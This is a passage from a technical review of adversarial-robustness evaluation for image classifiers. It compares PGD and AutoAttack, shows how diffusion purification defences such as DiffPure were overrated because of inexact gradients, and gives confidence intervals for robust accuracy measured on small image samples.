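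The fourth model is a WideResNet-50-2 from Salman and colleagues. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.7% in one study and 40.0% in the other. Its clean accuracy also differs, by 0.3 points, so the two groups probably used different weights or prepared the images differently. The gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is nearly the same in both studies, at 3.5 and 3.7 points.

### When the two attacks disagree about the better model

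Suppose model A beats model B by D points under PGD-100, and that AutoAttack lowers their scores by a further g_A and g_B points. Model A's lead under AutoAttack is then

$$D-(g_A-g_B).$$

The order reverses under AutoAttack if A's gap exceeds B's by more than D. Model A can therefore lose its lead because PGD-100 works less well against it than against model B.

This happens to the feature-denoising ResNet-152 in ARES-Bench. It beats the ARES ResNet-101 by 2.3 points under PGD-100, but its gap is 3.5 points larger, so it loses by 1.2 points under AutoAttack. The table shows this pair with three others:

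| Model ahead under PGD-100 | Model ahead under AutoAttack | PGD-100 scores | AutoAttack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, feature denoising | ResNet-101, ARES model | 48.8% and 46.5% | 41.0% and 42.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2, Chen and colleagues | XCiT-S | 48.4% and 46.0% | 42.4% and 43.1% |
| Swin-L, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 58.9% and 57.9% | 55.5% and 56.0% |
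| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues | WideResNet-101-2, Peng and colleagues | 51.20% and 51.02% | 47.60% and 48.96% |

The second and third pairs come from Reznik and colleagues and the fourth from Xie and colleagues.

In ARES-Bench, the feature-denoising model also loses its lead over a WideResNet-50, the XCiT-S and a ViT-S. The published scores can't show why the gap between its PGD-100 and AutoAttack scores is so large. Reznik and colleagues confirmed the ResNet-101's scores but did not test the feature-denoising model, so its scores come from ARES-Bench alone.

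Both attacks ran on the same images, so the choice of images can't explain why the feature-denoising model went from 23 images ahead under PGD-100 to 12 behind under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack ranking could still be different on the full validation set, because a lead of 12 images in 1,000 is small. The AutoAttack leads in the second and third pairs are even smaller, at seven and five images.

Reversals can also affect decisions about how to train a model. Liu and colleagues trained one Swin-B from scratch and another from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. Under PGD-100, the model trained from scratch scored 60.2% and the pre-trained one 59.2%. Under AutoAttack, the model trained from scratch was worse by 0.1 points, or one image. Someone using only PGD-100 would conclude that pre-training slightly harmed robustness, but the two models are practically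 tied under AutoAttack.

In other cases PGD-100 correctly shows an improvement but overstates its size. Liu and colleagues added label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, to their recipe for a Swin-S. The model's score rose by 1.1 points under PGD-100 but only 0.5 under AutoAttack. Label smoothing may have produced some of the apparent gain by making the cross-entropy attack less effective. Their final recipe, with all the tricks included, improved on the baseline by 8.1 points under PGD-100 and 6.9 under AutoAttack.

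### What a large gap suggests

Ten of the 11 ImageNet models that Xie and colleagues tested had gaps of 2.0 to 3.6 points between their PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracies. The other model, the mixed classifier from *MixedNUTS* (2024), scored 67.55% under PGD-100 and 58.31% under AutoAttack, a gap of 9.2 points. It combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. Before mixing, it applies a nonlinear transformation to the logits, which changes the network's confidence while barely affecting its accuracy.

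Cross-entropy depends strongly on confidence, so a transformation of this kind could easily weaken PGD. The results with other losses support this explanation. When Xie and colleagues kept PGD's 100 steps but replaced cross-entropy with the probability margin loss, the mixed classifier's score fell to 59.20%. The change of loss alone therefore accounts for 8.35 of the 9.24 points. Keeping cross-entropy but using Auto-PGD's adjustable step size lowered the score by only 0.31 points.

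The mixed classifier still has the highest AutoAttack score of the 11 models, but its lead over the second-placed Swin-L shrinks from 8.1 points under PGD-100 to 1.1 under AutoAttack. *MixedNUTS* did not exaggerate the classifier's robustness, which it reported as 58.50%. A rank correlation would not show how much PGD-100 overstates the lead. It is 0.991 across the 11 models, because the mixed classifier ranks first under both attacks and only one neighbouring pair swaps.

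The mixed classifier loses first place under AutoAttack on photographs from outside ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attacked five of the models on captioned pictures from the web. These pictures had no ImageNet labels, so they measured how often each model's prediction stayed the same. The mixed classifier came first under PGD-100 with 29.46%, and the next model had 22.76%. Under AutoAttack it came third with 16.64%, and all five models were within 1.3 points of one another.

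The largest gaps come from CIFAR-10. These scores are from the tests by Croce and Hein, with PGD's step size at a quarter of the budget:

| CIFAR-10 model | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.83% | 44.04% | 0.8 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.86% | 59.53% | 2.3 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.42% | 36.45% | 35.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 40.22% | 38.7 |
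| Wang and Zhang | 69.10% | 26.93% | 42.2 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 85.73% | 0.00% | 85.7 |

PGD was unreliable for ranking the 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The Pang model came first under PGD but last under AutoAttack, and the next three under PGD ranked 17th, 22nd and 16th under AutoAttack.

A gap of this size suggests that the defence interferes with the attack, for example by hiding gradients, and that the PGD score should be ignored. The defence may still provide some robustness. The Atzmon model kept about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the Pang model kept none. A gap of 6 to 10 points is harder to interpret, but it is large enough to justify rerunning PGD with a different loss, which takes no longer than the original run.

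A large gap is also a reason to doubt the AutoAttack score, because a defence that weakens one gradient attack may partly weaken others. The ten CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues tested provide a little evidence for this. Nine had gaps between PGD-100 and AutoAttack of 2.2 to 3.0 points, and the tenth, another mixed classifier, had a gap of 6.9 points. Their 17-attack ensemble also improved on AutoAttack most for the tenth model. One model can't establish a rule, but we would expect this result if the same feature of the defence weakened both PGD and parts of AutoAttack.

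### Why a small gap proves little

Let P be the PGD-100 score on a set of images, A the AutoAttack score and R_S the true robust accuracy on those images. PGD's attack error is

$$P-R_S=(P-A)+(A-R_S).$$

The first bracket is the gap, and the second is AutoAttack's attack error, which can't be negative. PGD-100's attack error is therefore at least as large as the gap, but the gap doesn't limit how large either attack's error can be. For example, if PGD-100 gives 35%, AutoAttack gives 34% and the true value is 20%, the gap is only one point, but the scores are 15 and 14 points too high.

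The gap can also be small because PGD already fools the model on nearly every image. Croce and Hein found that a CIFAR-10 model by Chan and colleagues had 1.89% accuracy under PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack. The gap is only 1.6 points, but that is 86% of the accuracy that remained under PGD.

Attacks with a common weakness can fail together. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for paper ballots, including a small network called ResNet-20. With the cross-entropy loss, PGD, Auto-PGD and a momentum version of PGD all suffered from gradient masking on this network. The clearest evidence is that none of the three reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 255/255, where the true robust accuracy should be zero. On one dataset the momentum attack left 16% accuracy, all of which must be attack error. On another, the single-step FGSM reached zero, although it is usually much weaker than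 the other three attacks.

Agreement between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is better evidence than agreement among those three, because most of AutoAttack's components don't use cross-entropy. But only Square Attack works without gradients, and it was by far the weakest component on the Engstrom ResNet-50. A defence that hides its gradients could therefore still appear more robust than it is under both PGD-100 and AutoAttack.

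## Which defences can look robust even under AutoAttack?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so its results are reliable only if the model meets two conditions. Its gradients must be accurate, because three of the attacks follow them. It must also give the same output every time it sees the same image, because all four attacks use the output to measure progress. An ordinary ResNet-50 meets both conditions, with or without adversarial training.

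Several kinds of defence can look robust even under AutoAttack. Some alter the image at random before classifying it, so the output and the gradient change from one query to the next. Purification defences pass the image through a second model that is supposed to remove the perturbation, so the attacker's gradient must pass through that model too. Other defences include a step without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, or solve a small optimisation problem for each image at test time. A defence may combine several of these methods.

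RobustBench keeps most such defences off its leaderboard. It excludes models whose gradient with respect to the image is zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation loop at test time. According to the organisers, these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The FAQ of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* says that adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, are valuable but slow to develop and impossible to standardise. The restrictions are meant to make accurate robustness estimates possible without them.

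The restrictions don't catch every problem, as the MeanSparse model's 3.2 points of attack error showed, so the leaderboard also flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack has included automatic checks for unsuitable models since September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Random outputs are easy to detect by submitting the same image twice, and vanished gradients by counting their zeros. But a deterministic defence with inaccurate gradients would pass both tests.

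In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) give two examples from CIFAR-10. DISCO, a network that tries to restore each pixel's original colour, had 47.18% robust accuracy under an attack that approximated its gradient and 0% under one that used the true gradient. SODEF, which adds a layer defined by a differential equation, fell from 57.76% to 49.28% under AutoAttack when they computed its gradient directly. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.69%, so the defence made it less robust.

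### DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50

Diffusion purification is the best-studied defence of this kind on ImageNet. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a defence called DiffPure, which uses such a model as follows:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image.
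2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, one small step at a time.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary ResNet-50.

The noisy image is

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (not the perturbation budget) and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.79 at the level DiffPure uses on ImageNet. On the 0-to-255 scale, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 59 levels, while a perturbation of 4 levels shrinks to 3.6. The noise is about 16 times as large as the perturbation, and the hope is that it drowns the perturbation out.

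Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike. But too much noise destroys the object in the picture, so the amount has to be a compromise. The method is appealing because the classifier needs no retraining and the same purifier can protect any classifier.

With DiffPure, the ResNet-50 had 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy at 4/255. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 random images. The Salman ResNet-50 scored 37.89% on the same kind of subset, so DiffPure appeared to beat adversarial training by about three points.

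### The cost of an exact gradient

DiffPure removes the noise in about 150 steps on ImageNet, and computing an exact gradient means backpropagating through all of them. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every step until the gradient is computed, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps at 256 by 256 pixels use up to 25 GB. At that rate, 150 steps would need about 750 GB for one image.

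Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction to reconstruct the intermediate images and compute the gradient. Memory use stays constant because the method doesn't store those images. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with steps of realistic size, the reconstructed images can drift away from those produced during denoising. Nie and colleagues checked the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer and found that smaller steps reduced the error, but this doesn't show how large the error is for a deep network.

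Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. This cruder method produced stronger attacks than the adjoint method, even with only four steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients, 62.93% with gradients from a four-step version, 50.12% with ten steps and 46.84% with 20 steps.

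Checkpointing makes it possible to compute exact gradients. The program saves only the image after each denoising step, then goes back through the steps one at a time to compute the gradient, recalculating the intermediate results it needs. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing on DiffPure and obtained 45.83% on 512 CIFAR-10 images, only about a percentage point below Lee and Kim's result with approximate gradients.

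### Averaging over the defence's randomness

An attack on DiffPure also has to cope with noise that the defence draws afresh for every query. A perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over K draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_k(x)),y\big),$$

where T_k(x) is the purified image from draw k. Suppose that the average gradient for one colour value is positive, but only a tenth as large as its standard deviation from draw to draw. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. An average over 10 draws has the right sign 62% of the time, and an average over 20 draws 67%. PGD uses only the sign, so with few draws many colour values move in the wrong direction at each step.

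Averaging gradients over random draws multiplies the computation. A 100-step attack with 20 draws needs 2,000 gradients per image. With a 150-step purifier, that means differentiating through 300,000 denoising steps. Lee and Kim estimated that a CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 attack steps, 20 draws and only 30 denoising steps would take almost ten days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

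Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients across draws can itself mislead an attack. If half the gradients push a colour value up and half push it down, the average can be close to zero even though each one is strong. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most defences that randomly transform the image have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

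### Approximating steps that have no useful derivative

Some defences contain a step that an attacker can't differentiate. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step when computing the output, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. If the step rounds colour values, for example, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged, because rounding changes the values so little.

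BPDA works only if its replacement for the purifier resembles the real one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure. Computing the gradient as if a diffusion purifier left the image unchanged therefore gives a poor gradient. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% when the gradient came from a shortened purifier. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. A high score under BPDA is thus weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

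### The randomised version of AutoAttack

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences. It runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, and averages each gradient over 20 draws by default. An evaluator who uses the standard version instead can get a score that is too high or too low.

A randomised defence's score can be too high because each gradient comes from a single random draw. When Auto-PGD halves its step, it also returns to an earlier image whose loss may have been high only by chance. Square Attack keeps changes to the image almost at random if the correct label's lead varies more from draw to draw than from one change to the next.

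The score can be too low because AutoAttack counts an image as broken after one success. Suppose the purifier misclassifies an image 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. If AutoAttack's four attacks each submit the image once, at least one will appear to succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A single success against a random defence may therefore be an accident, whereas the breakdown in the first section assumed that a success proves an adversarial example exists.

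Nie and colleagues found that the standard version of AutoAttack sometimes gave DiffPure a lower score than the randomised version, so they ran both and reported the lower score. This was more cautious than using either version alone, but both versions relied on adjoint gradients.

They also ran Square Attack separately, because it needs no gradients. It left DiffPure's ImageNet ResNet-50 at 62.88% accuracy, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. A random search doing worse than the gradient attack is mildly reassuring for a deterministic model, but it means little for DiffPure, whose randomness can disrupt the search as well as the gradients.

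### What counts as a correct answer?

A random defence has no single answer for an image, so an evaluator has to choose a scoring rule. Suppose that an altered image is misclassified in 30% of purifications. With nine purifications, the rules give:

| Scoring rule | Chance that the image counts as correct |
|---|---|
| One purification | 70% |
| Majority of nine | at least 90% |
| All nine must be correct | 4% |

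The right rule depends on how people use the classifier. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) points out that someone trying to get past a spam filter can resubmit the same picture many times and needs only one error. For such uses, the strictest rule is the most realistic. A majority vote gives a more stable answer but requires several purifications per classification.

Du and colleagues showed how much the rule can matter. *DiffAttack* (2023), which introduced an earlier attack on diffusion purification, reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and purified each final image 50 times, they got 61.57%. They also attacked the same 60 images three times. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, but only from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

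### DiffPure's revised ImageNet scores

These are the main evaluations of DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Images | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 512 | AutoAttack | Adjoint, 20 draws | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | ResNet-50 | 512 | PGD, 20 steps | Shortened purifier, 20 draws | 38.71% |
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100 | PGD, 50 steps | Exact, 20 draws | 22% |
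| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-50-2 | 512 | AutoAttack | Adjoint, 20 draws | 44.39% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-50-2 | 256 | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Exact, 16 draws | 29.69% |
| Du and colleagues | WideResNet-50-2 | 100 | PGD, 50 steps | Exact, 20 draws | 34% |

Kassis and colleagues' figure is for a majority vote over eight purifications. Robust accuracy fell to 12.11% when all eight had to be correct. Du and colleagues' figures combine 50 purifications. With a single purification, they got 24% for the ResNet-50 and 33% for the WideResNet.

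Lee and Kim's result already removed DiffPure's lead. They list 39.11% for the Salman ResNet-50 under 20-step PGD, slightly above DiffPure's 38.71%. Their clean accuracies for the Salman and Engstrom models match the published full-set figures, so the models probably weren't all tested on the same images, and a 0.4-point gap doesn't establish which model is better.

The 22% that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure is much lower, but they tested only 100 images. Accuracy on those images was 90% without purification or an attack, well above the 76% or so that an ordinary ResNet-50 achieves on the full validation set, so the images were probably easier than average. That should have raised the robust accuracy. The most likely reason for the drop is that their attack used better gradients. Memory limits had restricted Lee and Kim to at most ten denoising steps in their ImageNet attacks, and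 on CIFAR-10, attacks that used shorter versions of the purifier had been weaker.

Results with exact gradients also cast doubt on Lee and Kim's advice to use PGD instead of AutoAttack for purifiers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. With exact gradients, Du and colleagues got 42.75% with Auto-PGD and 41.76% with ordinary PGD. The accuracy of the gradient seems to matter more than the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD.

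Software meant to compute exact gradients can also be wrong. Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier checkpointing programs they examined. In some, rounding made the program evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different timesteps in the forward and backward passes. They reran DiffHammer's attack on CIFAR-10 with corrected gradients and required all ten purified copies of an image to be classified correctly. DiffPure's score fell from 22.66% to 10.16%.

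They also used the corrected code to test whether DiffHammer's selective approach helps. Under a majority vote, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for AutoAttack with ordinary averaging, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP it did worse than AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.80%. In these tests, correcting the gradients helped much more than selecting the draws, although Wang and colleagues' concern about averaging is reasonable in principle.

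The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its original evaluation gave 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that this evaluation had not differentiated through the guidance, the only way the input affects the output. When they included those gradients, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote.

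### Does purification remove the perturbation?

The new results also cast doubt on the original explanation of why purification works. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considered an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concluded that purifiers owe their robustness to unpredictability and have little ability to remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image. Kassis and colleagues add that the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it towards an output that the classifier misclassifies.

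Unpredictability still has some value if the attacker can't know the noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of about zero at 4/255, so even 22% would be an improvement, though less than adversarial training usually achieves. Combining purification with adversarial training may not help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model more robust, but Lee and Kim found the reverse. One such model scored 69.03% without purification and 58.24% with it.

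Developers of purifiers have responded mainly with new methods and stronger tests. Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that adds noise in several rounds, starting with small amounts, and reported 42.15% robust accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50. *Keep It Real* (2025) later attacked a version weakened to nine denoising steps. Accuracy averaged 28.1% between attack steps 50 and 100, with a low of 21.9%. The average is the fairer figure because the low partly reflects an unlucky draw of noise. Neither figure measures the full version's robustness.

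Kassis and colleagues also created an attack that makes smooth, spread-out changes, and it reduced DiffPure's ImageNet ResNet-50 to 0%. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the L-infinity norm, so that score can't be compared with results at 4/255. *TARO* (2026) tested a new purifier against this attack on CIFAR-10 and reported that the purifier remained substantially more robust than DiffPure, which scored 0%.

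Other recent work has adopted the critics' methods. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 draws on 512 images and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 20 draws and 200 attack steps.

### MANI-Pure's reported settings

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a more recent purifier that concentrates its noise in the fine patterns where perturbations tend to be strongest. They tested it at 4/255 on 1,000 random ImageNet images, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the classifier. This is a Transformer trained to match pictures with text, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for a ResNet-50.

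| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73.1% |
| PGD with 10 steps and 10 draws | 67.3% |
| BPDA with 10 steps and 10 draws | 67.3% |
| AutoAttack, standard version | 68.9% |

Several of these choices are good. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 images, more than any of the DiffPure evaluations above. They also used three types of attack, averaged gradients over the noise and stated their settings clearly. They say they kept the number of steps low to make the computation feasible, and other groups have made similar compromises. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), for example, used 512 images and 20 attack steps for an ImageNet ResNet-50.

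Even so, the attacks used relatively few gradients. Ten steps with ten draws require 100 per image, compared with 1,000 in Du and colleagues' ImageNet test and 4,000 in AMRM-Pure's. A short attack can miss weaknesses that a longer one finds. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, extending an attack to 180 steps and adding a restart of Auto-PGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points and another's by 2.5. This check used only 20 pages, so the 15-point drop is a rough estimate, with an interval from 2.5 to 30 points.

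Using AutoAttack's standard version is a bigger concern, because MANI-Pure adds random noise. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD, even though AutoAttack's gradient attacks run for 100 steps at a time. For a deterministic model, this would suggest a fault in the evaluation. Here, it probably happened because AutoAttack relied on single draws of noise.

Huang and colleagues' results for DiffPure suggest that their attacks were too weak, at least on CIFAR-10. Their PGD attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy only from 86.52% to 85.55% with the CLIP classifier, while Lee and Kim's reduced it from 90.07% to 46.84% with a different classifier. The choice of classifier is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since CLIP without a purifier scored 0% under AutoAttack.

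The paper also describes MANI-Pure as having the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. MANI-Pure's CIFAR-10 score is higher than any listed there, but RobustBench doesn't admit randomised models. The ImageNet score of 68.9% is better read as the result of a light test than as an estimate of robust accuracy. MANI-Pure is not necessarily a poor defence, and it might still be more robust than DiffPure under a stronger attack.

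### Adaptive attacks and comparability

DiffPure's history is a strong argument for adaptive attacks. Its evaluation used both versions of AutoAttack, averaged over 20 draws and included a gradient-free attack, which made it more thorough than most at the time. The remaining problem was with the gradients and was specific to DiffPure, and no fixed list of attacks would have corrected it. An attacker who knows the defence would try to correct the gradients, and a white-box evaluation is supposed to allow for that.

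However, an adaptive score depends on the skill and effort of the attack's designers. If one purifier scores 40% after a week of attack design and another scores 30% after six months, the second may well be more robust. A newly published defence also has an advantage over an old one, because fewer people have tried to break it. AutoAttack at least applies the same search to any two ordinary ResNet-50s.

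Automation could reduce this problem by putting the same effort into adapting attacks to each defence. One program that searches for a suitable attack on each defence was tested on 24 of them. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten defences, and did about as well or better on the rest. Such a program can use only the techniques its designers include, so it could easily miss an error like MimicDiffusion's missing gradient.

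For now, it makes sense to report AutoAttack and an adaptive attack separately. The AutoAttack score can be compared with those of other models of the same kind, and the lower of the two scores is the better estimate for a deterministic defence. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should save the altered images from both attacks and score them again with the same number of fresh purifications before comparing the results. Publishing those images would let other researchers check the score without repeating days of computation.

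## How uncertain is a score from 500 or 1,000 images?

If a model has 35% robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen images, the choice of images alone makes that figure uncertain by about 3 points either way. With 500 images, the margin is 4.2 points. Both margins can be calculated without repeating the experiment, because each image has only two possible outcomes.

Give an image a score of 1 if the model still classifies it correctly after the attacks, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of 1s that the same attacks would produce on all images of the kind being studied. A randomly drawn image differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by −p with probability 1 − p. The variance of its score, which is the average squared difference, is therefore

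$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far the score on a random sample typically falls from p:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For p = 0.35 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.2275/1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators use the measured score instead.

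With several hundred images, the sampling error roughly follows a normal distribution, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators kept drawing new random samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests of language models, and it applies equally to images.

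| Images | Standard error at 35% | 95% margin either way | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.13 points | 4.2 points | 30.8% to 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.51 points | 3.0 points | 32.0% to 38.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.67 points | 1.3 points | 33.7% to 36.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.21 points | 0.4 points | 34.6% to 35.4% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A margin of one point requires (1.96/0.01)² × 0.2275 ≈ 8,700 images, and half a point requires about 35,000. The margin depends less on the score itself. With 1,000 images, it is largest at a robust accuracy of 50%, where it is 3.1 points, and falls to 2.5 points at 20%.

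These margins apply to one model's score. The margin for the difference between two models tested on the same images is usually smaller, because the models tend to fail on many of the same images.

### Scores near zero

The simple formula works well for a score of 35% on 500 images but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the standard error is zero if a model gets every item wrong, wrongly implying that the score has no uncertainty. If the model gets only one, two or three of 500 images right, the interval includes negative accuracies.

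Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They consider the simple formula adequate for tests with thousands of items.

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate value of p would imply, instead of the one implied by the measured score. It contains every p that satisfies

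$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p̂ is the measured score and z = 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 350 correct out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 32.1% to 38.0%, almost the same as the simple one. For 2 correct out of 500, the simple interval is −0.15% to 0.95%, while the Wilson interval is 0.11% to 1.45%.

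Evaluations of purification defences sometimes use 100 images or fewer. Du and colleagues reported a score of 22% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on 100 images. If those images were a random sample, the Wilson interval is 15% to 31%. For tests this small, the evalstats package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides default methods based on simulations with fewer than 100 items.

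Undefended models commonly score 0 out of 500. If a model's true robust accuracy is p, the probability that it gets no image right is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. For p = 0.6%, this is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 0.6% is still just compatible with a score of 0. On the full validation set, 0.6% would be 300 images. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a score of 0 out of n is 3/n. The Wilson interval reaches slightly further, to 0.76%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

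If the attacks stayed within the budget, a score of exactly zero has no attack error, because the model failed on every image tested and its true robust accuracy on those images is therefore also zero. The only remaining uncertainty is about the images that were not tested.

### The full validation set or new images?

An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. This could be the score that the same attacks would produce on all 50,000 validation images, or the score on new images of the same kind, of which the validation set is only a sample.

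Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *New Report*, a summary of their work, that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also reflect the selection of the benchmark's items. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

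The formula above is for new images. For the validation set, it slightly overstates the error, because the sample already contains part of the set. The finite-population correction accounts for this. With N images in the full set,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{full set}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The second square root is 1 when n = 1 and 0 when n = N, because testing every image leaves no sampling error. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the same factor for random subsets of language-model benchmarks.

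For 1,000 images out of 50,000, the factor is 0.99, so the margin for a score of 35% shrinks only from 2.96 to 2.93 points. With 5,000 images, it shrinks from 1.32 to 1.25 points. Estimating the validation-set score to within one point takes about 7,400 images instead of 8,700.

The correction matters more when the sample is a large fraction of its source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) predicted the spread of language-model scores for samples such as 30 of the 40 problem templates at one difficulty level. Leaving out the finite-population terms made the predictions wrong by 13% to 35%.

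Published definitions of robust accuracy usually refer to a fixed set of images. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), for instance, defines it over a particular finite set. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) argues that a fixed target also makes sense for a public benchmark, because anyone repeating the test would use the same items. Someone deciding whether to use a model on new photographs needs to estimate its accuracy beyond the test set, and even a test on all 50,000 images then has a margin of 0.4 points.

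That margin is valid only if the new images come from the same source as the old ones. The ARES ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 13 points lower on the newly collected images of ImageNet-V2 than on the validation set. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large. The new images were harder for the model, and an interval calculated from the validation set can't account for that.

### Drawing equally from each class

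The validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 classes, so an evaluator can build a balanced subset of 1,000 images by drawing one at random from each class. This prevents easy or difficult classes from being overrepresented by chance. The remaining error comes from differences between images of the same class.

Let p_c be the score on all 50 images of class c. The variance of a single image's score is the sum of a part due to differences between classes and a part due to differences within them:

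$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_c)+\overline{p_c(1-p_c)},$$

where the bar means an average over classes. An ordinary random sample is subject to both parts, but a balanced one only to the second. Suppose the class scores average 35% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. The first part is then 0.04 and the second is 0.1875, so the margin for 1,000 balanced images is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.1875/1{,}000}\approx 2.7\text{ points}.$$

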